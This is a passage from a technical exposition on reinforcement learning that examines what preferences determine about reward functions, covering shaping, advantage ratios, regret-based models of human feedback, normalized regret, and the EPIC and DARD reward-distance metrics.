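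In the second environment, repeating an action serves the same purpose as laying copies of a unit end to end in Suppes and Winet's construction of a scale. Whole trajectories can also provide a scale if there are enough of them. For example, suppose a task never ends and has a single state, a discount factor of ½, and three actions with rewards of 0, x and 1, where x is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Taking the middle action once and then the worst action forever returns x. Taking the best action on the second move and the worst on all others returns ½. If the agent prefers the first trajectory, x is above ½, and we can next compare that trajectory with one that takes the best action on the second and third moves, which returns ¾. Each comparison halves the range in which x can lie. A ranking of trajectories can therefore determine a ratio as precisely as we like, but only when the task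 allows this kind of repetition.

### How choices between lotteries determine the ratio

Lotteries over trajectories can determine the ratio even in a small task. Suppose we offer the agent right for certain, or a lottery that gives left with probability p and the losing gamble with probability 1 − p. The agent is indifferent when

10p + 0 · (1 − p) = 6,

so p is 0.6. This is the indifference probability of M: having M for certain is exactly as good as a 60% chance of L against N. In general, the step from M to L is a fraction 1 − p of the whole distance from N to L, and the step from N to M is the remaining fraction p. The ratio of the two steps is therefore (1 − p)/p, or 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

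We can compute any ratio of return differences from indifference probabilities. If we measure the probabilities p₁ to p₄ for four trajectories against the same best and worst trajectories, the return difference between the first two divided by that between the last two is (p₁ − p₂)/(p₃ − p₄). The ratio is therefore determined by which lotteries the agent would choose, but whether it measures preference strength is a separate question.

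The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern established when a single set of utilities can account for all of an agent's choices between lotteries. They used four axioms:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers L to M and M to N, some lottery between L and N is exactly as good as M. This is the continuity axiom.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two it prefers. This is the independence axiom.

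*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates their theorem that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if a linear utility function represents them. "Linear" means that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The utility function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so ratios of utility differences are determined. This requires continuity. If an agent would not accept even a tiny risk of N for a chance at something better than M, it has no indifference probability for M, and the ratio is undefined.

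The theorem assigns utilities to whole outcomes and doesn't by itself provide a reward function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) applies it to histories, which are sequences of everything that has happened so far. The reward for a move can then be the change in utility from adding the move to the history. This reward may depend on the entire past, so the paper adds another axiom to obtain a reward that depends only on the agent's most recent experience. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also adds one axiom to the original four, to extend utility theory from single choices to sequences of decisions. Ratios of utility differences therefore exist for a wider class of agents than those with a reward function of the form R(s, a, s').

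For agents that do have such a reward function, Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between lotteries determine the rewards up to positive scaling, shaping with a potential that is equal at all starting states, and arbitrary changes for unreachable moves. The first of the proof's two steps uses the uniqueness of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with returns as the utilities, to show that two reward functions produce the same choices exactly when the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant.

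Skalse and Abate prove this step with indifference probabilities. The best and worst trajectories from a given start are the reference points, and every other trajectory is as good as some lottery between them. Any other reward function that produces the same choices must give the same probabilities for these lotteries. For example, if a second reward function gives left a return of 8 and the losing gamble a return of −2, it must give right 0.6 · 8 + 0.4 · (−2) = 4. These are the returns that shaping produced earlier.

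The second step shows that, apart from altering unreachable moves, scaling and shaping are the only ways to change the returns in this way. We already know that shaping subtracts a constant from every return. For the converse, suppose that the returns under two reward functions differ by the same constant for every trajectory from the start. Choose any later state s and a fragment that leads to it in n moves. The return of a trajectory that begins with this fragment is the fragment's return plus γⁿ times the return from s onward. The total return and the fragment's return each differ by a fixed amount between the two reward functions, so the return from s onward must also differ by a fixed amount, whatever the agent does after s. This amount, Φ(s), is the potential that transforms one reward function into the other. In the example, the original and shaped returns differ by 10 − 8 = 2 from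 the start and by 20 − 12 = 8 from L, which are the potentials we began with.

### Why the policy ordering does not determine it

The agent in the running example never chooses between lotteries of this kind. It chooses a policy, and the environment determines whether the gamble wins. Successor redistribution can therefore change the ratios of return differences while leaving every policy's value the same. Suppose that the gamble's first move gives +4 when it reaches L and −4 when it reaches N. Winning now returns 14 and losing returns −4. The gamble is still worth 5, but the ratio (left − right) / (right − losing gamble) falls to 4/10.

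| Reward function | Left | Right | Winning gamble | Losing gamble | (Left − right)/(right − losing gamble) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Doubled | 20 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Shaped, with Φ(start) = 2 and Φ(L) = 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | −2 | 2/3 |
| Multiplied by −1 | −10 | −6 | −10 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Redistributed, +4 and −4 | 10 | 6 | 14 | −4 | 0.4 |

The amount 4 is arbitrary. If the gamble gives +x for reaching L and −x for reaching N, the ratio is 4/(6 + x). By choosing x, we can produce any value except zero. At x = −6, losing is as good as going right, and the ratio is undefined. All these reward functions rank policies the same way, so we can't infer anything about this ratio from the policy ordering except that it isn't zero.

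Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same policy ordering exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and successor redistribution turns one into the other. Choices between lotteries over trajectories rule out redistribution, except on impossible transitions. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible result, so redistribution can change the rewards only for impossible transitions. The policy ordering therefore determines the ratios of return differences between possible trajectories from the same starting state.

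When the environment involves chance, the agent cannot produce some lotteries. To find the indifference probability in the example, we needed a lottery with a 60% chance of going left and a 40% chance of losing the gamble. No policy produces it, because any policy that sometimes loses the gamble wins it equally often.

The problem remains even if rewards can depend only on the state and the action, and not on where the action leads. Skalse and colleagues note that this restriction makes redistribution on its own impossible, but Skalse and Abate point out that it can still be combined with shaping, by giving each action the average of its shaping terms. In the example, let Φ be −16 at L and 0 elsewhere. The first move now gives −8 for left, 0 for right and −4 for the gamble whatever its result, and leaving L gives 36. Left still returns −8 + 18 = 10, but winning the gamble returns −4 + 18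 = 14 and losing it returns −4, so the ratio is again 0.4.

### Does the agent prefer winning the gamble to losing it?

Under the original rewards, winning returns 10 and losing returns 0. With x = −10, winning returns 0 and losing returns 10, and the agent still ranks all policies in the same way. Its choices of policy are therefore consistent with preferring to lose. The agent has no more decisions to make after the gamble, so we can't infer which outcome it prefers from its later behavior either.

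If preferences are only dispositions to choose between the available policies, then the agent has no determinate preference between winning and losing. Its preferences over lotteries are incomplete, which violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. This needn't be a flaw in the agent, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions versions of the theory without the completeness axiom. On this dispositional view, every reward function that fits the policy ordering describes the agent equally well, and the ratio of 2/3 reflects only our choice of one of them.

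One reply is that preferences also include what the agent would choose in other circumstances. Suppose the gamble always led to N. Under the original rewards, the agent would be indifferent between going right and a policy that goes left with probability 0.6 and gambles otherwise. Under the redistributed rewards, that probability would be 5/7, or about 0.71. The agent could have one of these dispositions even if it never encounters the altered gamble. But to learn which one it has, we would have to assume that its reward function stays the same when the environment changes, and its behavior in the original environment can't confirm this.

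Even choices in every possible environment may not distinguish two reward functions that disagree about which result of an action is better. Skalse and Abate give an example in which an action can either keep the agent in its current state or move it to another. One reward function gives 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving, and the other gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. All other rewards are zero. Whatever the transition probabilities are, this action has a positive expected reward under both functions, and every other action has an expected reward of zero. The two functions therefore rank all policies alike in every environment.

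We can also assume that the agent cares only about where it ends up, not how it got there. Winning the gamble is then exactly as good as going left, so x is 0 and the ratio is again 2/3. Under this assumption, the policy ordering does determine the indifference probability. A policy that goes left with probability 0.2 and gambles with probability 0.8 reaches L 60% of the time and N 40% of the time. Its value is 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 5 = 6, the same as going right.

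The assumption is plausible for someone who values only the money at the end of a bet, but not for someone who enjoys winning or hates losing. In the running example, both people could rank all policies identically, so we need some other knowledge of the agent to justify the assumption. Without the assumption, we can learn only about the gamble's average result from policy choices. Left is better than right by 4, right is better than the gamble as a whole by 1, and the ratio of these differences is 4 under every redistribution.

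## Ratios of advantages between actions

An agent's choices between policies reveal only the average result of each action, so a measure built from those averages, such as the advantage, should not change under successor redistribution. In the running example, the optimal advantages at the start are 0 for left, −4 for right and −5 for the gamble. The candidate measure is the ratio of two advantages. For right and the gamble it is (−4)/(−5), or 4/5, which means that going right loses four fifths as much expected return as gambling.

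### Why the ratio survives all three changes

Potential shaping leaves advantages unchanged because it lowers Q(s, a) and V(s) by the same Φ(s). The Bellman equations show why. Guess that V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s). The new Q(s, a) is then the expected value of

R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')].

The two γΦ(s') terms cancel, which leaves the old Q(s, a) minus Φ(s). Averaging this over the policy's actions gives V(s) − Φ(s), which matches the guess. The Bellman equations have only one solution, so the guess is correct.

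Successor redistribution doesn't change Q, so it doesn't change the advantages either. Positive scaling multiplies every advantage by the same constant, which cancels in the ratio.

The converse also holds. Suppose two reward functions give some policy the same advantages A but different state values, V₁ and V₂. Skalse and colleagues shape the first reward function with the potential Φ = V₁ − V₂. This changes its Q from A + V₁ to A + V₂, which matches the second function's Q. Two reward functions with the same Q for the same policy must give every action the same expected reward in each state, so they can differ only by a redistribution. The same argument works for optimal advantages.

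If two reward functions have the same ratios between optimal advantages across all states and actions, one set of advantages is a multiple of the other. The multiple must be positive because optimal advantages are never positive. The two reward functions therefore differ by some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution, which are exactly the changes that preserve the policy ordering. As long as some action is worse than another, the full set of optimal advantage ratios contains the same information as the policy ordering.

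These ratios also show the direction of preference, unlike ratios of return differences. If we multiply every reward by −1, the gamble becomes the best option and the optimal advantages become −5, −1 and 0.

### The baseline policy and the state

An advantage is relative to a baseline policy. If the baseline picks actions uniformly at random, the ratio of right's advantage to the gamble's is (−1)/(−2), or 1/2 instead of 4/5. Each ratio is the same for every reward function with this policy ordering.

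Subtracting one advantage from another in the same state removes the baseline. Left is better than right by 4, and right is better than the gamble by 1, under either policy. These differences match only because the agent in the example has no further decisions. Suppose that L has a second exit, which gives a reward of 14 instead of 20, and that a careless policy uses it half the time. Under that policy L is worth 17, so left is worth 8.5 and the gamble 4.25. Left is then better than right by 2.5, and right is better than the gamble by 1.75. The ratio of these differences falls from 4 to about 1.4, although the agent has the same rewards and options. Optimal advantages are a more natural measure of preference because they exclude the effects of the agent's later mistakes.

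Advantages can also be compared across states. In L, taking the exit with reward 14 has an optimal advantage of −6, which is 3/2 times the advantage of going right at the start. Shaping doesn't change this ratio, because each advantage compares actions within a single state. For the same reason, the two states can belong to episodes with different starts, which was a problem for differences between trajectories.

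The meaning of a ratio across states is less clear. The bad exit's loss of 6 occurs one move into the episode, so from the start it counts for only 0.5 · 6 = 3. The bad exit is therefore a worse mistake than going right if we measure each mistake when the agent makes it, but a less serious one if we measure both from the start.

### How advantages add up to policy values

The performance difference lemma turns this bookkeeping into a general formula. The lemma comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. If A is the advantage function of an old policy, then

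J(new) − J(old) = the expected value of A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …,

where the states and actions are those that the new policy produces.

The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* derive the formula by repeating one step. The difference between the two policies' values at a given state is the average advantage of the new policy's first action, plus γ times the difference between their values at the next state. That second difference can be expanded in the same way, and so on along the trajectory. After n steps, the remaining difference is multiplied by γⁿ, so it vanishes as n grows.

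We can check this on the version of the example with two exits from L, using a new policy that goes right half the time and otherwise goes left and takes the bad exit. Going right contributes ½ · (−4) = −2. The bad exit contributes ½ · 0.5 · (−6) = −1.5, where the ½ is the chance of reaching L and the 0.5 is the discount. The new policy should therefore be worth 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. Computing its value directly also gives ½ · 6 + ½ · 7 = 6.5.

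The lemma lets us interpret the ratio of 4/5 in terms of choice. A policy that always goes right loses 4 relative to the best policy, and a policy that gambles with probability p and otherwise goes left loses 5p, so the agent is indifferent between them when p is 4/5. We don't need to know whether the agent would rather win or lose the gamble, or assume that it cares only about where it ends up, because it could actually follow either policy.

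The formula uses advantages from the old policy but frequencies from the new one. A large advantage in a state that the agent rarely visits may therefore contribute very little to a policy's value.

### Changing the payments, the odds and the menu

Optimal behavior doesn't determine the ratio. If the reward for leaving M rises from 12 to 18, going right is worth 9, and its advantage becomes −1. Going left is still optimal, but the ratio falls to 1/5. In general, if going right is worth m, the ratio is (10 − m)/5, and left is the only optimal choice whenever m is below 10. An observer who sees only optimal behavior therefore can't rule out any positive value of the ratio.

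The agent also ranks the three actions in the same order before and after this change, with left first, right second and the gamble last, so we can only tell the two agents apart by their preferences about policies that randomize. The original agent would give up going right for a policy that gambles less than 80% of the time and otherwise goes left. The altered agent would do so only if the policy gambled less than 20% of the time. The ratio therefore passes the test of distinguishing agents that rank the same options in the same order.

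The ratio of advantages works less well as a measure when the environment changes. Suppose the gamble leads to L 75% of the time instead of 50%. The gamble is then worth 7.5 and its advantage is −2.5, so the ratio of right's advantage to the gamble's doubles to 8/5. But the rewards haven't changed, and the agent wants L, M and N as much as before.

| Situation | Left | Right | Gamble | Right/gamble |
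|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0 | −4 | −5 | 4/5 |
| Rewards doubled | 0 | −8 | −10 | 4/5 |
| Shaped or redistributed | 0 | −4 | −5 | 4/5 |
| Leaving M pays 18 | 0 | −1 | −5 | 1/5 |
| Gamble reaches L 75% of the time | 0 | −4 | −2.5 | 8/5 |
| New option worth 12 | −2 | −6 | −7 | 6/7 |

The last row shows that the ratio also depends on the menu. Adding an option worth 12 raises the baseline, which lowers every old option's advantage by 2 and changes the ratio. Taking differences between advantages fixes this, since left is still better than right by 4 and right is still better than the gamble by 1. But the differences change with the odds. When L becomes more likely, the gamble becomes better than right, and the difference between them goes from 1 to −1.5.

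An advantage measures how much an act matters in the circumstances, not how much the agent wants an outcome. Someone desperate to catch a flight loses almost nothing by leaving home ten minutes late if the roads are empty, but may miss the flight if they are jammed. The traveler wants to catch the flight just as much in either case. If two routes are both certain to get the traveler there on time, it doesn't matter which one they take.

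In the example, we can separate the probability from the difference in returns. Compared with going left, the gamble has a 50% chance of ending in N instead of L, and the return through N is 10 lower. Its advantage is therefore −½ · 10 = −5. At the new odds, it is −¼ · 10 = −2.5. Dividing each advantage by its probability gives the same gap of 10 between the outcomes. But to calculate this gap, we had to assume that reaching L through the gamble is as good as reaching it by going left. Successor redistribution can make that assumption false without changing any advantage at even odds.

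Advantages are therefore specific to one environment, and so is the basic form of the performance difference lemma. The course chapter *Approximate Planning* notes that this form compares different policies in one decision process, and that comparing values across decision processes requires other versions of the lemma.

### Human preferences that track regret

If advantages describe the importance of acts, we can ask whether people's stated preferences follow advantages or rewards. The question arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which engineers show people pairs of short trajectory fragments, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. The usual model assumes that people compare the sum of rewards within each fragment, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*,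 proposed that people compare regret instead. The regret of a fragment is the sum of the optimal advantages of its actions, with the sign reversed:

regret = −[A*(s₀, a₀) + A*(s₁, a₁) + …].

In both models, the larger the difference between two fragments, the more likely a person is to prefer the better one.

Consider a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one fragment the agent moves two steps toward the goal, and in another it moves two steps away. Both fragments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts indifference. But each step away has an advantage of −2, because the agent must take another step to undo it. The regrets are therefore 0 for the first fragment and 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts a preference for the first.

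To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gave +50 and hitting a sheep gave −50, and either one ended the episode. Each move gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions stated all these amounts in dollars. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of fragments. After removing subjects who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

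They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss on answers it had not been fitted to, where lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.69, the partial return model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. A loss of 0.62 roughly corresponds to giving a typical answer a probability of 54%, and a loss of 0.57 to giving it 57%. The regret model did better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

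A second analysis tested whether people consider more than the rewards in a fragment. Among pairs of fragments with the same difference in partial return, subjects tended to prefer the fragment that improved the vehicle's position more, as measured by the optimal values of the fragment's first and last states. The correlations were at least 0.3. The researchers also used each model to learn reward functions from the answers, then computed the best policy for each reward function. With small samples, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often. With larger samples, both models always produced one, though the regret model usually performed slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the data solely to improve the partial return model's performance, so the comparison was not biased against that model.

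Because the game had no chance events, the regret of a fragment equals the optimal value of its first state, minus both the rewards in the fragment and the optimal value of its last state. A person who cares only about outcomes, including those still to come, could therefore produce the same preferences as a person who judges decisions, and the experiment can't distinguish them. It is still good evidence against partial return.

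They would differ when outcomes depend on chance. In the running example, winning the gamble and losing it both have a regret of 5, because the agent made the same decision. A person who follows the regret model exactly would therefore be indifferent between the two fragments, however much better L is than N. The paper acknowledges that the model assumes people prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes. It suggests that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they do.

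The subjects had also learned the payoffs from the instructions, so their answers show how people compare behavior when they know what it is supposed to achieve, not how strongly they want something for themselves.

### What regret-based preferences reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited preferences generated by regret are enough to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. The optimal fragments are exactly those with zero regret, so they rank highest, and the ranking therefore shows which actions are optimal in each state. Partial return does not guarantee this. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. If people never make mistakes, partial return ranks the three results the same way whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risky action is optimal only if the prize is above 10.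 Under the regret model, both results of the risky action rank above the safe action when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9.

The paper attributes this to regret expressing preferences over lotteries, which can reveal a cardinal utility function. The theorem establishes less, since reward functions with the same optimal policies can have any ratio of advantages. In the running example, an error-free person who ranks single moves by regret gives the same ranking whether the advantages at the start are 0, −4 and −5 or 0, −1 and −5. To find the ratio, we would need longer fragments whose summed advantages rank differently for different ratios, or a person whose mistakes become rarer as the differences grow.

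### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

In the follow-up paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens if people's preferences track regret but engineers still assume partial return. Both models add up a number for each move and compare the totals, so an algorithm that fits those numbers to regret-based preferences learns approximate optimal advantages, even if its designers treat them as rewards.

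If the advantages are exact, an agent that treats them as rewards still behaves optimally. The best available reward in every state is 0, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and the agent collects exactly 0 by always taking an action with zero advantage. This holds for any discount factor. Using advantages as rewards is a case of potential shaping, with the optimal value of each state as its potential. In the running example, the potentials are 10 at the start, 20 at L, 12 at M and 0 at N. After shaping, going left gives 0 and going right gives −4. The gamble gives 0 or −10, an average of −5, and leaving any of the three states L, M and N gives 0.

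Someone who read these numbers as the agent's rewards would conclude that the agent doesn't care whether it leaves L, M or N. Used as rewards, the numbers rank every policy correctly and keep the ratio of right's advantage to the gamble's at 4/5, but they don't show which outcomes make left the best choice.

The loss matters when the environment changes. If going left began to lead to N, an agent with the original rewards would go right, for a return of 6. An agent whose reward for going left is fixed at 0 would keep going left and earn nothing under the original rewards. Shaping alone would have handled this change, because the shaped reward depends on the next state, while a learned advantage depends only on the state and the action.

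Learned advantages also contain errors, and Knox and colleagues tested how much harm these errors do when an agent treats the advantages as rewards. They did 1,080 runs, using 90 small grid worlds, three sizes of training set, two fragment lengths, and preferences with and without noise. In each run they compared an agent that took the action with the highest learned advantage in every state with one that treated the advantages as rewards and planned ahead.

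The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the better agent could be predicted from loops, which are fragments that end where they began. The planning agent never finishes if some loop has a positive total, because it can circle forever, and it always ends the episode if every loop has a negative total. Which behavior is better depends on whether the agent should finish the task. In the other 2 runs, both agents were close to optimal.

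These errors arise because people's comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward. The fragments they compare are equally long, so the constant adds the same amount to both totals. The constant doesn't affect an agent that picks the action with the highest advantage in each state, but it can determine whether a planning agent tries to end the episode. Including moves after the end of the episode, each with a reward of 0, pushed the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0.

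In a separate test in 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true rewards, as expected of a well-shaped reward function. In all these experiments, the regret model generated the preferences, so the results show what follows if people judge by regret but provide no new evidence that they do.

Knox and colleagues apply the same interpretation to language models such as ChatGPT. Developers fit a score to people's preferences between replies, call it a reward, and train the model as if each reply ended the task, even in a conversation with many turns. This amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, a choice the developers did not explain. If the score is instead an optimal advantage, the developers don't need to make this choice, because the best reply is the one with the highest score. The training procedure stays the same, but the score now measures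 how much worse a reply is than the best one available at that point in the conversation. A low score could mean that the reply leads to a bad outcome, or only that a much better reply was possible.

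## Normalized regret and other ways to fix a scale

A ratio of advantages depends on which action we put in the denominator. Normalized regret settles this by always dividing by the largest loss that any policy could suffer:

normalized regret of a policy = (J of the best policy − J of this policy) / (J of the best policy − J of the worst policy).

The best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The measure is undefined if every policy has the same value. In the running example, left is worth 10, right 6 and the gamble 5, so a policy that always goes right scores (10 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. This score equals the ratio of right's advantage to the gamble's, because the agent makes only one decision and the gamble is the worst option.

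The score doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of J. Shaping shifts every J by the same amount, which cancels in each difference, and scaling multiplies every J by the same constant, which cancels when we divide. Successor redistribution doesn't change J. Multiplying every reward by −1 swaps the best and worst policies, so Right's score changes from 0.8 to 0.2.

### Normalized regret as an indifference probability

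Suppose that before the task begins, the agent draws lots and follows the best policy with probability q and the worst policy otherwise. The expected return is

q · J(best) + (1 − q) · J(worst).

The agent is indifferent between this mixture and some other policy when the two have the same value. Solving for q gives

q = (J of this policy − J(worst)) / (J(best) − J(worst)),

which is 1 minus the policy's normalized regret. For right, q is 0.2, which is the same mixture of 20% left and 80% gamble that the ratio of advantages gave.

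Drawing lots at the start to choose between two policies always has the same value as some single policy. The draw is not quite a policy itself, because a policy gives the probability of each action in each state and can't depend on an earlier draw. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) describes each policy by the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The possible sets of frequencies form a convex shape, so any mixture of two policies has the same frequencies, and therefore the same J, as some single policy.

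The action probabilities of that policy may not be a simple average. In the version of the example where L has a second exit with a reward of 14 instead of 20, the best policy goes left and takes the good exit, for a J of 10. The worst gambles and takes the bad exit, for a J of 3.5. An even mixture of the two has a J of 6.75. To match it, a single policy must go left half the time, gamble half the time, and take the good exit from L with probability 2/3, because two thirds of the mixture's visits to L come from the best policy.

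The environment can therefore always produce the lottery needed for a policy's indifference probability, which isn't always true for a trajectory's. Each score corresponds to a tie in the policy ordering, and together the scores rank all policies, so they contain the same information as the ordering. Differences between scores also add up. Left is better than right by 0.8 and right is better than the gamble by 0.2, so left is better than the gamble by 1.

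### What a new option does to the score

Suppose the agent gets a fourth action at the start, which always leads to N and gives a reward of 0 on the way. This action is worth 0, so the worst available J falls from 5 to 0, and right's normalized regret falls from 0.8 to (10 − 6)/(10 − 0) = 0.4. The old rewards and returns are unchanged, and the agent would never choose the new action.

| Situation | Best J | Worst J | J of right | Normalized regret of right |
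|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Rewards doubled | 20 | 10 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Shaped, with Φ(start) = 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Redistributed on the gamble | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| New action that always leads to N | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 |
| New action worth 15 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Gamble reaches L 75% of the time | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The last row shows that the odds matter too, as they did for advantages. The gamble is now worth 7.5, so right becomes the worst option.

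Adding a new worst option changes only the unit. The gamble's score falls from 1 to 0.5 and right's falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so right's score is still 0.8 times the gamble's. Adding a new best option changes the unit and moves the zero from which we measure losses. In both cases, left's advantage over right is still four times right's advantage over the gamble.

After the agent gets the new action, it is still indifferent between going right and a mixture of 20% left and 80% gamble. It is also indifferent between going right and a mixture of 60% left and 40% N. Normalized regret now uses N instead of the gamble as its point of comparison because N is the worst option, not because the agent's attitude to M has changed.

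### Should the measure depend on what is possible?

A defender can reply that the score should be relative to the available options. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that the absolute size of a loss is uninformative because it depends on the scale of the rewards, and that we should compare the loss with the total reward that was available. We should consider even a tiny loss large if the gap between the best and worst policies is barely bigger, because the policy has then lost almost everything it could.

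This is a good reason to judge performance by normalized regret. If a robot's policy loses 4 units of reward, an engineer can't tell whether to worry, but a loss of 80% of the available range is clearly bad. The score should change when the options change, just as a mark of 60 is more impressive on an exam that most students fail.

The idea that an agent's attitudes depend on the menu of options is a weaker defense of normalized regret as a measure of preference strength. If the agent's attitudes did depend on the menu, we would expect some of its trade-offs among the old options to change when a new one appeared, but the agent ranks all the old policies and all mixtures of them exactly as before. To say that its preference for left over right has halved, we would have to accept that a preference can change in strength without affecting any choice among the options it concerns.

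The range also depends on how an engineer models the task. If a model of a delivery robot includes an action that drives it into a wall, that action can account for most of the range, even though no sensible policy would take it.

We could avoid this by fixing the reference points in advance. If we always measure against left and the gamble, right keeps its score of 0.8 after the new action appears, and the new action scores (10 − 0)/(10 − 5) = 2. But then the scores no longer stay between 0 and 1, and we again have to choose a reference ourselves. Changing the odds of the gamble would still change the scores.

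### Comparing whole reward functions

Researchers use the same kind of normalization to compare reward functions. An engineer who has learned a reward function from data wants to know how far it is from the true one. The usual method is to train a policy on the learned function and evaluate it on the true one. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function.

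An agent can also do well even though the reward function it learned is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Checking the learned function's error on a data set isn't enough either, because a function with low error on the data can still produce a policy with large regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* explains that this happens mainly because optimizing a policy changes which situations the agent encounters.

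Comparing the rewards number by number is no better. In the running example, the exit rewards are 20, 12 and 0. The straight-line distance between this list and its double is about 23, although both lead to the same behavior. If we shrink the rewards to a thousandth of their size, the distance between them and their negatives is only about 0.05, although they lead to opposite behavior.

We can remove the arbitrary parts of each reward function before comparing them. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with utilities for a single choice. Preferences between gambles determine the utilities except for their zero and unit, so we can shift each list of utilities to give the same chosen outcome a utility of 0, then divide the list by its size. Any two utility functions that produce the same preferences are then identical.

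For reward functions, the first step has to remove potential shaping, and ideally successor redistribution too, by choosing one canonical representative for all the shaped and redistributed versions. The second step divides this representative by a norm, a measure of size that doubles when the rewards double. The result can then go into an ordinary distance formula.

### Removing shaping by averaging

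EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the method that Gleave and colleagues propose, replaces each reward R(s, a, s') with

R(s, a, s') + the average of [γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Here A is a random action, and S and S' are independent random states, from distributions that the user chooses. To see why this removes shaping, let m be the average of Φ over those random states. Shaping changes the four terms by

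- γΦ(s') − Φ(s),
- γ[γm − Φ(s')],
- −[γm − Φ(s)],
- −γ[γm − m],

and these add up to zero.

EPIC then samples moves from a coverage distribution, which the user also chooses, and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical reward functions on those moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 when the functions are perfectly correlated to 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Multiplying either function by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so the distance doesn't depend on the unit of reward.

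Because EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, it can't remove successor redistribution. This is partly deliberate, since Gleave and colleagues want a comparison that remains useful if the environment changes, and redistributed rewards can make different actions optimal when the transition probabilities change. In one of their grid worlds, two reward functions have the same optimal policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent can slip, one of them makes it worthwhile to take a longer route away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27, while an evaluation that only trained policies in the grid without slipping might treat them as equivalent.

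Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from following one reward function's optimal policy when the other is the true one. They also note that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same value, so regret is zero however much the reward functions differ.

In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, EPIC correctly estimated the distance between equivalent reward functions as less than 0.001. A simpler method that correlates the returns of whole episodes gave a distance of 0.56 for one equivalent pair, because the episodes began in different states and shaping changed their returns by different amounts.

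The researchers also trained agents in a maze using four learned reward functions. Two of these, at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true function, produced agents with returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true function. The other two, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced returns of −27 and −31. The pattern was similar in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

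The result depends on which moves the sample covers. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function that matched the true one except for a larger reward at a spot far from the goal. Its distance from the true reward function was only 0.017 when the sample came from random movement, which rarely reached that spot, but 0.40 when the sample combined random movement with an expert's. Agents trained on the designed function did badly, with a return of −30.

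### Avoiding impossible moves

EPIC has to look up rewards for moves between arbitrary pairs of states. In the running example, these might include going left and arriving in N, which never happens. A learned reward function can assign almost any value to such a move because it wasn't trained on anything similar. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, compare this to asking for the reward when a household robot teleports across a room.

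DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) uses a model of the environment to draw the random next states, so most of the transitions it evaluates are possible or nearly possible. Like EPIC, it removes potential shaping by averaging and removes positive scaling by using correlation. It does not remove successor redistribution.

Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD and EPIC in a simulation where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. They built a reward function that matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible move and assigned random values to impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. Agents trained on this reward function did as well as agents trained on the shaped rewards.

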